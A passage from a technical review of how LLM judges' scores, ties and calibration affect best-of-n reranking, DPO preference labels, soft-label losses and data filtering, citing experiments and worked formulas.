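Ratings also changed when Girrbach and colleagues repeated a request with random sampling. Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Because the scores fall in a narrow range, a change of one point can decide which answer is chosen.

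In JETTS, judges rated answers from 1 to 5, and the most lenient judges often gave all ten candidate answers the same high score. Performance could then range from very poor to nearly the best possible, depending on which of the tied answers the system returned. An average over random tie-breaks doesn't show how little the judge contributed to the choice.

### Remedies and their costs

Recalibrating the scores with a strictly increasing function doesn't help, because the winner and any ties stay the same. Landesberg fitted increasing curves that mapped the judges' scores to the reference scores. This improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed recovery, which fell by 0.3 percentage points. To improve the selections, the developer has to get more information from the judge about answers to the same prompt.

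One way is to show the judge two answers at once. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs with the same GPT-5 judge. The judge tied 59.8% of the pairs when it scored the answers separately and 3.9% when it compared them directly. Recovery, now measured for a choice between two answers, rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of the pairs tied under separate scoring had different reference scores. When direct comparison produced a winner in those pairs, it was the better answer 78.5% of the time, so the judge could evidently detect many differences that its separate scores didn't reflect. Both recovery figures are inflated by 500 pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

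The gain from pairwise judging with two answers may not carry over to larger pools. In a full round, the judge compares every pair in the pool, and the system returns the answer with the most wins. In JETTS, full rounds beat separate ratings on seven of the eight datasets. But in Landesberg's tests on pools of four, they did worse than separate scores. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The rounds also used at least twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and the 79.8% is so far from GPT-5's result in the main benchmark that the two tests can't be directly comparable. Still, a developer should test pairwise judging on pools of the intended size before adopting it.

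*Averaging* several scores for each answer gives finer values than whole numbers and reduces random error. With five scores per answer, Landesberg cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%. Accuracy in this test rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so the averaged scores often favoured the wrong answer among those previously tied. Son and colleagues averaged 64 scores for each maths solution and found that the average of just eight was within 5% of the scale's range of that result, on average. That is half a point on a ten-point scale, which can still be more than the gap between the two best answers. Averaging also can't remove a judge's consistent mistakes. Even with 64 scores per solution, GPT-OSS-120B's top choice was wrong on about a third of the problems.

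An *expected score* gives a similar refinement from a single call. Before a judge writes its rating, it assigns a probability p(k) to each possible number k, and the expected score is the sum of k · p(k). Suppose two answers tie because the judge's most likely rating for both is 8. If the probabilities of 7, 8 and 9 are 10%, 60% and 30% for the first answer and 30%, 60% and 10% for the second, their expected scores are 8.2 and 7.8, so the first ranks higher.

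Girrbach and colleagues tested expected scores on 1,000 prompts, each with answers from 22 language models, and compared the judges' rankings with those of GPT-5-Mini. Replacing 1-to-10 ratings with expected scores raised the rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama-3.3 70B and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene-1, a model trained as a judge. But it lowered the correlation from 0.40 to −0.15 for Qwen3 14B, and Prometheus, another trained judge, didn't follow the required format, so it produced no usable expected scores. For Qwen3 14B and Prometheus, a small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations did better than the 1-to-10 ratings, though it needs labelled examples. The test measured agreement over all 22 ranks, so it doesn't show how often each method found the best answer.

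| Method | Calls for 4 answers | Calls for 16 answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating per answer | 4 | 16 | Frequent ties at the top |
| Expected score | 4 | 16 | Needs token probabilities, and fails with some judges |
| Average of five ratings | 20 | 80 | Leaves consistent mistakes in place |
| Full round of pairs | 6 | 120 | Cost grows with the square of the pool |

Judging each pair in both orders, to guard against a preference for whichever answer comes first, doubles the last row.

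Averaging uses many of its judge calls on answers that have no chance of winning. Landesberg simulated a method that scores every answer once, then gets more scores for the top two only if they are less than 10 points apart on the 100-point scale. It needed 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20 and reached 51.0% accuracy, almost the same as with five scores for every answer.

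## What do preference labels for DPO need?

DPO needs a judge that picks the right winner in the training pairs, and it gains more when those winners are good answers. The size of the judge's score gaps doesn't matter. The kind of mistake the judge makes is important, because random mistakes mostly weaken training, while the policy learns consistent ones.

### The loss and its gradient

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the objective of online RL. They took the first section's formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, divided it by the factor Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and solved for the reward:

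r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

A policy's probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer. Z(x) cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the difference between the two rewards is the quantity h from the first section. The DPO loss, −log σ(h), is thus the usual reward-model loss with the policy itself as the reward model. For one pair, its gradient is

∇L = −β · σ(−h) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)].

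Each training step moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻. The factor σ(−h) weights the pair. It starts at 0.5, when the policy equals π₀ and h is 0, then falls to 0.12 when h reaches 2, or rises to 0.88 if the policy moves the wrong way and h reaches −2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a policy trained without this weight could degenerate. The coefficient β scales the step and also enters h, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from π₀ before the weight drops.

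The judge's scores do not appear in DPO's gradient, so low reward variance does no direct harm. For this reason, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a study of why online training often beats DPO, rules out low reward variance as an explanation of its results.

A small gap between two answers' scores can still harm the labels indirectly. If the judge's scores vary between calls by more than that gap, the label may be wrong, and a tie gives no label.

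### Forming pairs from n answers

When a policy samples several answers to a prompt, the developer can choose which pairs to train on, and the judge's accuracy matters only on those pairs. Suppose the policy samples each of the four example answers once.

| Pairing rule | Wrong labels, judge A | Wrong labels, judge B | Average quality of preferred answer, A | Average quality of preferred answer, B |
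|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Best against random | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Best against worst | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Judge B makes its one mistake more often when its top answer is paired with a random one. If each judge's top answer is instead paired with the one it ranks worst, both judges label their own pair correctly, but judge B's preferred answer is only the second-best, and the best answer never enters the training set.

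How much this matters depends on how strongly the preferred answer determines the result. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if preferred answers come from one distribution, π⁺, and rejected answers come independently from another, π⁻, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to π₀ · (π⁺/π⁻)^(1/β).

Suppose the preferred answer is the best of n samples from π₀ and the rejected one is a separate random sample. As in reranking, the best of n has density n Fⁿ⁻¹ relative to π₀, where F is the score quantile. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is therefore proportional to π₀ · F^((n − 1)/β). With β = 1, this is the distribution of answers from best-of-n reranking. With n = 5 and β = 0.1, it is the distribution from best-of-41. The formula depends on the judge only through its ranking of answers, and mostly through the top of that ranking,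 though real training usually stops well short of the minimum.

Pan and colleagues tested how the chosen and rejected answers each affect DPO, with Tulu 3 8B SFT as the policy. For each prompt from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, they ranked five answers with a strong reward model, then trained the policy on different pairs of them. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers and the result is adjusted for their length. The policy scored 12.7 before DPO and 36.5 after training on pairs of the best and worst answers.

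| Quality of the answer that varies | Best answer preferred, rejected answer varies | Worst answer rejected, preferred answer varies |
|---|---|---|
| High | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Medium | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| Low | 34.5 | 25.8 |

Replacing low-quality preferred answers with the best ones raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while replacing high-quality rejected answers with the worst ones raised it by 2.9. In another test, changing only the rejected answers widened the average score gap from 1.34 to 4.51 but raised the win rate by only 0.8 points.

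Ivison and colleagues, however, found no gain from better source models in their comparison of DPO and PPO. They divided the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers into strong, middling and weak groups and trained a policy on pairs from each. The policies averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 over a broad set of tests. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement with Pan and colleagues, who found much smaller differences on grade-school maths than on AlpacaEval. But Ivison and colleagues also saw no clear benefit on instruction following, which they measured partly with AlpacaEval.

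Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that a larger pool of answers did not reliably improve results under the common rule of pairing the best answer with the worst, even though a larger pool should supply better preferred answers. They used four starting policies from the Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B families and raised the number of answers sampled per prompt from 5 to 200. Results fluctuated or declined, most clearly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

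To find out why, they sampled 200 answers per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. They kept the answers nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, together with the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring answers. These seven answers form 21 kinds of pair, and they trained each of the four policies on each kind, for a total of 84 runs. Rejecting the answer at μ − 2σ worked better than rejecting the lowest. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about three points above pairing the highest with the lowest. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.6%. None of the 84 trained policies fell below its starting point.

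Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because training on best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. An extremely bad answer is easy to tell from a good one, so the policy may learn little from comparing them. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes another problem with large pools. As the pool grows, the preferred answers concentrate at the top of the distribution, and the data contain fewer comparisons that connect answers of middling quality. The analysis concerns reward models, but DPO minimises the same kind of loss.

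Xiao and colleagues propose a practical rule of preferring the best of all n answers and rejecting the worst of five random ones. Results mostly improved under this rule as n rose to 200. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but if the scores follow a normal distribution, it lies only about 1.2σ below the mean on average. The exact score of the rejected answer therefore probably matters less than avoiding the very lowest scores.

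The gain from the extra samples is also modest. With 400 samples, the rule reached a win rate of 49.1% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 42.0% for best against worst in the researchers' own runs. But an earlier group had published 48.2% for best against worst with five samples.

Pairing the best response with a random one may be good enough. Pan and colleagues cite a study by Khaki and colleagues in which this performed about as well as pairing the best with the worst on several tasks. However, it requires the judge to get closer comparisons right, as judge B's errors show.

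### Random and consistent errors

Two equally accurate judges can affect a policy differently if they make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose each labels 80% of pairs correctly, but the first makes its mistakes at random and the second always picks the longer answer, which is better in 80% of pairs. When the shorter answer is better, the first judge is still right 80% of the time, while the second is always wrong. Training on the first judge's labels gives the policy a weaker push towards good answers, whereas training on the second's teaches it to write longer ones, and collecting more of those labels reinforces its preference for length.

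The weakening is easy to calculate. If P is the true probability that one answer beats another, and a judge flips each label with probability η below 1/2, *ROPO* (2024) proves that the probability DPO learns at its optimum is

P + (1 − 2P) · η.

With P = 0.9 and η = 0.2, this gives 0.74. The better answer is still preferred, but h falls from 2.2 to about 1.0. *ROPO* calls DPO "not noise-tolerant" because random label flips change the learned probability, although they never reverse the order of the two answers if the flip rate is below 50%.

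The gradient leads to the same result. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5 and a wrong label exactly reverses that pair's update, so randomly flipping 20% of the labels leaves 60% of the average update. As the policy improves, correctly labelled pairs lose weight and mislabelled ones gain it, which stops the policy from moving as far as it would with clean labels.

In experiments, moderate random noise in the labels did limited damage. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, on a set of planning tasks was 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped, 81.5% with 20% and 79.6% with 30%. The policy before DPO won 47.7%. Heavier noise did more damage. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), accuracy at telling preferred from rejected answers fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the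 share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%. Changing the loss can partly correct for random noise. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) tested a version of DPO that allows for flipped labels, and it clearly beat the original on noisy data.

Such corrections don't work for a consistent preference unless the developer knows what the preference is. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model with DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena. Its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes, while instruction following improved by more than six points in both cases. The researchers suggest that Arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. These labels came from people, but DPO would treat a judge's consistent preference in the same way. The Arena data also had their own prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of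 the labels.

A judge's preference for its own style can decide the label when only one answer in a pair has that style, so this bias does the most harm when a dataset mixes answers from several models. UltraFeedback gave the best average result of the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tested, even though it seems at risk of this bias because GPT-4 scored answers from 17 models, including its own. Any such bias was therefore too small to outweigh the value of the labels.

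### Fixed and fresh pairs

Even perfect labels cover only the answers in the dataset. During DPO training, the policy may start to give answers that the judge never compared with any others. Pan and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, DPO can't raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data. In a real network, the probabilities of missing answers do change because the same parameters produce every answer, but the judge has no influence on which of them rise.

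The loss can even push probability towards answers outside the pair. Because h depends only on a difference, it rises if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that when the two answers together lose probability, other answers must gain it, since the total is always 1.

One remedy is to sample fresh answers from the current policy and have a reward model or judge label them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compared this with training on fixed pairs, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise online posts. The researchers trained a reward model on the same human preferences they used for ordinary DPO. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt, paired the highest-scored with the lowest-scored, and trained on these pairs with the same DPO loss and settings. GPT-4o compared the trained models'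 summaries with human-written ones.

| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO on fresh pairs from the starting policy | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO on fixed pairs, then on fresh pairs | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Fresh pairs helped without any new human labels. This is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the data it learned from. The paper also proves that training through a reward model and training directly with DPO lead to the same policy if optimisation is ideal and both networks can represent the same set of rewards.

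Its explanation is that checking an answer is often easier than writing one. A rule for recognising good summaries may be simple enough to learn from a few examples, while a policy that writes them is more complex. Training a reward model finds a simple rule, and RL then searches only among the policies that score best under simple rules. DPO has to search among all policies with the same limited data.

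Three experiments support this. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at best-of-n reranking as one of the policy's size, which suggests that checking summaries is simple. When the task was to write a two-word summary, which made writing only slightly harder than checking, fresh pairs raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2. When quality was measured by word overlap with a hidden reference summary, which makes checking as hard as writing, fresh pairs brought no gain (0.352 against 0.354).

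Other explanations fit these results too. Two-word summaries leave the policy less room to move away from the fixed data, so fresh answers help less. In the overlap test, a reward model that isn't given the reference may give poor labels. The main comparison also changed the pairing rule along with the freshness of the answers, because the fresh pairs were the extremes of 25 answers and the fixed pairs were not. But the two tests without a gain suggest that the pairing rule isn't the whole explanation.

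In broader tests, the advantage of training on fresh answers is smaller. Ivison and colleagues trained policies with DPO and PPO on the same five preference datasets, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the training data fresh, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 if the preferred answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 if they were poor.

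Fresh pairs also give a policy repeated chances to exploit a judge's consistent errors. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used online DPO to train small models to give harmless answers, with judges of different strength. When the judge was a weak DeBERTa model, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting point, as scored by the same judge, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten points. Results varied widely between runs. For Gemma-2B, the fall averaged 12.4 points, with a standard deviation of 14.1.

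Fresh pairs can also be chosen by selecting the prompts on which the policy is least certain, and then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. For Gemma-2B, this prevented the collapse, with an average fall of only 0.4 points. In most other settings it did no better than choosing pairs at random, and each round of training took about 20 times as long.

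## Should a judge's confidence be passed on to DPO as a soft label?

A soft label can convey how strongly one answer is preferred to another, which a hard label can't. But the usual soft-label loss needs correct probabilities, and in several experiments hard labels worked better.

### The target that a soft label sets

The quantity h in the DPO loss equals βm, where m is the policy's log-probability margin between the two answers, relative to the starting policy. With p as the probability that y₁ is the better answer, the soft-label loss is

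L = −p log σ(βm) − (1 − p) log σ(−βm).

Its derivative with respect to m is β[σ(βm) − p], which is zero when σ(βm) = p. The loss is therefore lowest at

m* = ln[p/(1 − p)]/β.

A label of 0.5 gives a target of zero, so the policy keeps the starting ratio between the two answers' probabilities. A label of 0.8 gives a target of 1.39/β, and the target grows without limit as the label approaches 1.

A plain label is a soft label with p = 1, so it sets no finite target for the reward gap. Azar and colleagues made this point in their critique of DPO, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) restates it. If one answer always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite reward gap, and the best policy never gives the losing answer, for any β. Fisch and colleagues prove that DPO approaches the same limit when every answer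 appears in only one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each answer. In that setting, β affects only how fast training approaches the limit.

Most preference datasets have a single label per pair. Even if people would choose y₁ only 80% of the time, a single recorded vote for y₁ sets p = 1. Networks share parameters between answers, so votes on similar pairs partly average out, and developers stop training before the margins become extreme. But a judge that computes 0.8 and outputs only the winner gives the same label every time, so collecting more of its labels doesn't recover the 0.8.

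### The cost of wrong confidence

If a judge gives a probability of 0.99 where 0.80 is correct, the target margin becomes 4.60/β instead of 1.39/β, which is 3.3 times too large. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the policy would have to multiply the odds between the two answers by 4¹⁰, or about a million, to match the correct label. To match the overconfident label, it would have to multiply them by 99¹⁰, or about 10²⁰. An answer of several hundred tokens can absorb part of such a change in small steps, but the policy still has to move much further from its starting point. If the judge is underconfident and gives 0.60 instead of 0.80, the target margin falls to 0.41/β, less than a third of the correct value.

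The damage from overconfidence grows as training goes on. Each pair's weight in the update is p − σ(βm), where p is the label and m is the margin. This weight starts at p − 0.5, which is 0.49 for the overconfident label of 0.99 and 0.30 for the correct label of 0.80. When the margin reaches 1.39/β, the correct label's weight falls to zero, but the overconfident label's weight is still 0.19.

If a judge inflates the log-odds of every pair by the same factor, raising β by that factor restores all the targets. A developer who tunes β on the quality of the trained policy may correct the error without noticing it. But no choice of β can correct a judge that is overconfident about essays and well calibrated on maths, because the targets for essay pairs would still be too large relative to those for maths pairs.

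Probability calibration, which makes no difference to reranking, is thus the main requirement for this loss, but it isn't enough on its own. A judge that gives 0.6 to its preferred answer in every pair and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its labels contain no more information than plain ones.

### One error rate for every pair

The simplest way to avoid infinite targets is to assume that every label is wrong with the same probability ε. *Conservative DPO*, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses the loss

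−(1 − ε) log σ(h) − ε log σ(−h).

This is the soft-label loss with p = 1 − ε for every pair, known elsewhere as label smoothing. With ε = 0.1, the target is 2.20/β for every pair, whether it is an obvious win or a near tie.

As *Provably Robust DPO* points out, smoothing limits the effect of each label but doesn't undo the errors. Suppose one answer is certainly better, but 40% of the labels on such pairs are wrong. The average label is then 0.6. Smoothing with ε = 0.4 turns every 1 into 0.6 and every 0 into 0.4, which pulls the average down to 0.52, even further from the truth. The paper's *robust DPO* instead uses

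[−(1 − ε) log σ(h) + ε log σ(−h)]/(1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.4, this gives a label of 3 to the answer marked as the winner and −2 to the one marked as the loser. The better answer's label then averages 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, which is correct. The paper proves that if labels flip at random at a known rate, the loss on noisy labels equals, on average, the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels.

In robust DPO, the weight of a pair never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, so a mislabelled pair keeps pushing the policy the wrong way no matter how far the policy has already moved. Robust DPO also needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%.

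In the paper's main test, GPT-2 Large learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier's score served as the measure of true quality. The researchers flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, plain DPO scored 0.88. Conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, scored 0.83, and robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as plain DPO with clean labels. But when the researchers used the noisy labels to train a reward model for PPO, smoothing raised the policy's score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust correction raised it to 0.94.

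This test suited robust DPO unusually well. The errors were random and had a single rate, as the proof assumes, and the researchers had discarded pairs whose true scores were within 0.1 of each other, so the model was right to learn near-certain preferences. Robust DPO also did best on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, with ε set to 0.1, but by a smaller margin. Llama-2-7B's win rate rose by 45.8% with plain DPO, 39.2% with conservative DPO and 51.2% with robust DPO. A judge's errors tend to cluster on close pairs, so any single error rate is likely to be too high for the easy pairs and too low for the hard ones.

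### A confidence for each pair

The soft-label loss can use a different p for each pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes another way to use these probabilities. It replaces the probability of the preferred answer with a weighted geometric average, π(y₁)ᵖ · π(y₂)¹⁻ᵖ, and reverses the weights for the rejected answer. After the same substitution in π₀, the loss simplifies to

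−log σ((2p − 1)h).

Under the geometric loss, a pair with p = 0.5 has no effect, and a pair with p = 1 has the usual DPO loss. For values of p in between, a pair's weight starts at p − 0.5, as it does with soft labels, but the weights then differ. With p = 0.8, the soft-label weight reaches zero when h is 1.39, while the geometric weight is still 0.18. The probability therefore changes the size of the geometric weight but doesn't set a value of h at which that weight reaches zero.

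Azar and colleagues' alternative to DPO, *identity preference optimization* (IPO), sets a finite target even for hard labels. Its loss is (m − 1/(2β))², and the soft-label version replaces the target 1/(2β) with (2p − 1)/(2β). Because this target is linear in p, overconfidence when p is near 1 does much less harm than it does in DPO.

| Loss | Target margin, p = 0.80 | Target margin, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
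| Plain DPO | No limit | No limit |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 2.20/β | 2.20/β |
| Soft-label DPO | 1.39/β | 4.60/β |
| Soft-label IPO | 0.30/β | 0.49/β |
| Geometric DPO | No limit | No limit |

Developers tune β separately for each loss, so the targets are best compared within a row. Raising the judge's confidence from 0.80 to 0.99 multiplies the soft-label target by 3.3 with DPO but only by 1.6 with IPO.

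The geometric-averaging paper compared these losses by training PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, as the policy, with probabilities from the larger PaLM 2-L. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred the trained policy's answers to its own.

| Task | Before DPO | Plain | Soft | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.2 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Helpful dialogue | 62.6 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
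| Harmless dialogue | 62.8 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Planning | 47.7 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Planning, mostly low confidence | 47.7 | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 |
| Planning, no labels of 0.8 or more | 47.7 | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |

Soft-label DPO did worse than plain DPO on five of the six datasets, and the gap was widest where no label reached 0.8. Soft-label IPO beat plain IPO on only two. Geometric DPO did best of the three DPO losses on all six, but never beat plain DPO by more than three points.

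The soft-label policy had poor win rates even though it had learned the preferences well. When the researchers used the trained policies to predict which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer, the soft-label policy was the most accurate on average. Plain DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on familiar kinds of pairs to 61.6% on pairs that included GPT-4's answers. The researchers attribute the poor win rates to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, most of the training data lay around two actions, one with a low reward and one with a high reward. The soft-label loss fitted the preferences accurately, but the policy's most likely action was still a low-reward one. Greedy decoding, which the researchers used in the language experiments too, favours the policy's most likely output.

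A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that the soft-label target balances reward against distance from the starting policy, while win rates don't measure that distance. Lowering β would have raised all the soft-label targets, but the paper's plot comparing β values covers only plain and geometric DPO, which did best at 0.1 and 0.3. PaLM 2-L also both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the experiment shows how well each loss does according to one judge. It can't show what happens when that judge's probabilities are wrong.

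### Training on score gaps

A developer with a reward model can skip the probability and use the score gap itself. If g is r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), Fisch and colleagues train the policy to minimise

(g − h)².

The squared loss sets a target margin of g/β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap g is the log-odds that y₁ wins, so a soft label of σ(g) sets the same target. But at the start of training, a pair with a gap of 10 produces a gradient on the margin ten times as large as a pair with a gap of 1 under the squared loss, and only about twice as large under the soft-label loss. Mistakes in the largest gaps therefore do more harm under the squared loss.

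The method needs no preference labels on the training pairs, and the reward model scores each answer only once, before training. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible answer and the rewards are correct, the policy that minimises the method's loss is also the best policy for online RL with a KL penalty. The reward model doesn't have to follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but the differences between its scores have to be the right size.

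Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version, which trains the policy to do well under the least favourable of several plausible reward models, since no single one is certain to be right. In practice, it adds a penalty for giving low probability to answers that the starting policy would produce. They tested the methods on summaries of online posts, using training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The regression methods performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data, where the pessimistic versions did especially well. Some of the pessimistic versions used reward models trained on subsets with different length preferences, so a developer has to suspect a length bias in advance to build them.

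*Reward-aware preference optimization*, from the 2024 technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models, also trains towards score gaps, but it compares probabilities instead of log-odds. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy's implied preference probability, σ(h), to the reward model's, σ(g). The soft-label loss minimises the same divergence with the two probabilities swapped. Both divergences are zero when h = g, but minimising them gives different results when the policy can't match every gap.

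*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines plain labels, which show which answer won, with rating gaps, which show by how much. The ratings help most when the gap is large, because labels can hardly distinguish one large gap from another. A reward gap of 5 means that the better answer wins 99.3% of the time, and a gap of 8 means 99.97%, so it would take thousands of labels to tell them apart. Viano and colleagues prove that with accurate ratings, the amount of data needed no longer grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

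Their first method, RDPO, uses the loss −log σ(h − (β/β₁)g). The weight of a pair stays above one half until h reaches (β/β₁)g, so pairs with a large gap push for longer. The coefficient β₁ sets how far training relies on the ratings, with smaller values giving them more influence. The second method, ML-RDPO, adds a regression term to the ordinary DPO loss:

−log σ(h) + (g − h)²/(2V),

where V is the assumed variance of the errors in the gaps. The regression term keeps the target finite, slightly above g.

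Viano and colleagues trained three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's ratings, and compared the policies' answers with GPT-4's on two benchmarks. RDPO came first in three of the six tests and second or third in the others. ML-RDPO came first in two and reward-aware preference optimization in one, though Viano and colleagues found the latter hard to tune. Methods that used only labels or only ratings did worse in all six.

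They then swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of the pairs. Performance barely changed with β₁ = 1/10, but with β₁ = 1/40 it fell quickly as more pairs were swapped. At the usual β of 0.1, these settings multiply the rating gaps by 1 and 4 respectively. So even very poor ratings need not make RDPO worse than DPO if the developer knows to give them little weight.

### Where the probability comes from

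The soft label most often comes from the judge's token probabilities. The developer asks the judge which answer is better, takes the probabilities of the two possible replies and rescales them to add up to 1. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* does this with the answers in both orders and averages the results. On the original pairs in popular preference datasets, most of these probabilities lay between 0.95 and 1, so the paper created new pairs of more closely matched answers to get a wider spread.

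Probabilities that high may be justified for easy pairs, but they may also come from the judge's training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO leaves a model's output probabilities overconfident, because the loss rewards a larger margin over the starting model without keeping the absolute probabilities accurate. A judge tuned on preferences could be overconfident for the same reason. Asking the judge to write down a probability may be better than using its token probabilities. In Landesberg's comparison, stated probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.12, against 0.27 for token probabilities.

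Repeated votes are a third source. If a judge picks y₁ in four of five samples, p is 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.18. If all five votes go to y₁, p is 1 and the target is infinite again, so the developer needs to smooth the estimate. For example, adding one imaginary vote for each answer turns five out of five into 6/7, or 0.86. However, votes from one judge measure its consistency, not its accuracy.

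The last source is a score gap put through the logistic function, which gives the right probability only if the gap is on the right scale. In the first section's example, a gap of 3 marks gave 95% when the true figure was 70%. Dividing the gap by 3.5 first gives 70%. *Temperature scaling* does the same for any source of probabilities by dividing the log-odds by a constant T. Turning 0.99 into 0.80 requires T = 3.3. Fitting T requires pairs with trusted labels, ideally from each kind of prompt, since a single T has the same effect on the targets as a change in β.

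*Who can we trust?* (2026) recalibrates judges without human labels by comparing them with each other. It ranks texts and doesn't use DPO, but it fits quality scores to the judges' token probabilities with the same soft-label loss. Eight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters compared 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. With one judge at a time, plain labels gave a ranking closer to people's than soft labels did for six of the eight judges. With all eight judges pooled, soft labels did better, with a rank correlation of 0.494 against 0.473.

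The study's explanation is that a single judge's probabilities often contradict each other, as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Plain labels at least discard the unreliable size of each preference. With several judges, many of the contradictions average out. The study improved the pooled ranking further by estimating a separate scale for each judge together with the quality scores, so that noisy judges counted for less. That method can't detect a bias all the judges share, such as a preference for longer responses.

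These results suggest using plain labels, or geometric weighting, for a single judge whose calibration nobody has checked. Soft labels are a better choice when a developer can pool several different judges or recalibrate one on trusted labels.

### Doubt and disagreement

A probability of 0.7 can mean that seven in ten users prefer the first of two jokes, or that a judge is unsure which of two proofs is correct. For the jokes, 0.7 is the true preference, and the soft-label target of 0.85/β is the right one to learn. For the proofs, 0.7 measures only the judge's doubt, because just one of them is correct. The soft label is still a reasonable hedge, but a correctness check would move it to 0 or 1, so the developer may do better to run the check or drop the pair.

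The wording of the request affects whether the judge reports its own doubt ("How sure are you that A is better?") or disagreement among users ("What share of users would choose A?"). A judge can be quite confident that users are split. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* presents soft labels as a way to represent differences between people, but its labels come from one model's token probabilities, so they may mostly reflect that model's doubt. The paper leaves labels based on several people's votes to future work.

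Even a perfectly accurate preference probability omits information that DPO could use. Viano and colleagues point out that a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones can each be evenly matched, though a policy should imitate the first pair and avoid the second. Both pairs get a label of 0.5 and a score gap of zero, so a developer needs each answer's absolute score to tell them apart.

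## What does data filtering need?

Developers filter training data in three ways. They keep good answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which the policy learns to imitate them. They drop preference pairs with doubtful labels before DPO. They also drop some prompts along with all their answers. The properties a grader needs depend on whether the filtering rule compares answers to the same prompt or scores on different prompts.

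| Purpose | Rule within a prompt | Rule across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep good answers | Keep the best answer, or the top half | Keep every answer that scores above 0.6 |
| Drop doubtful pairs | Drop a pair if the grader prefers the rejected answer | Drop a pair if its score gap is below 0.3 |
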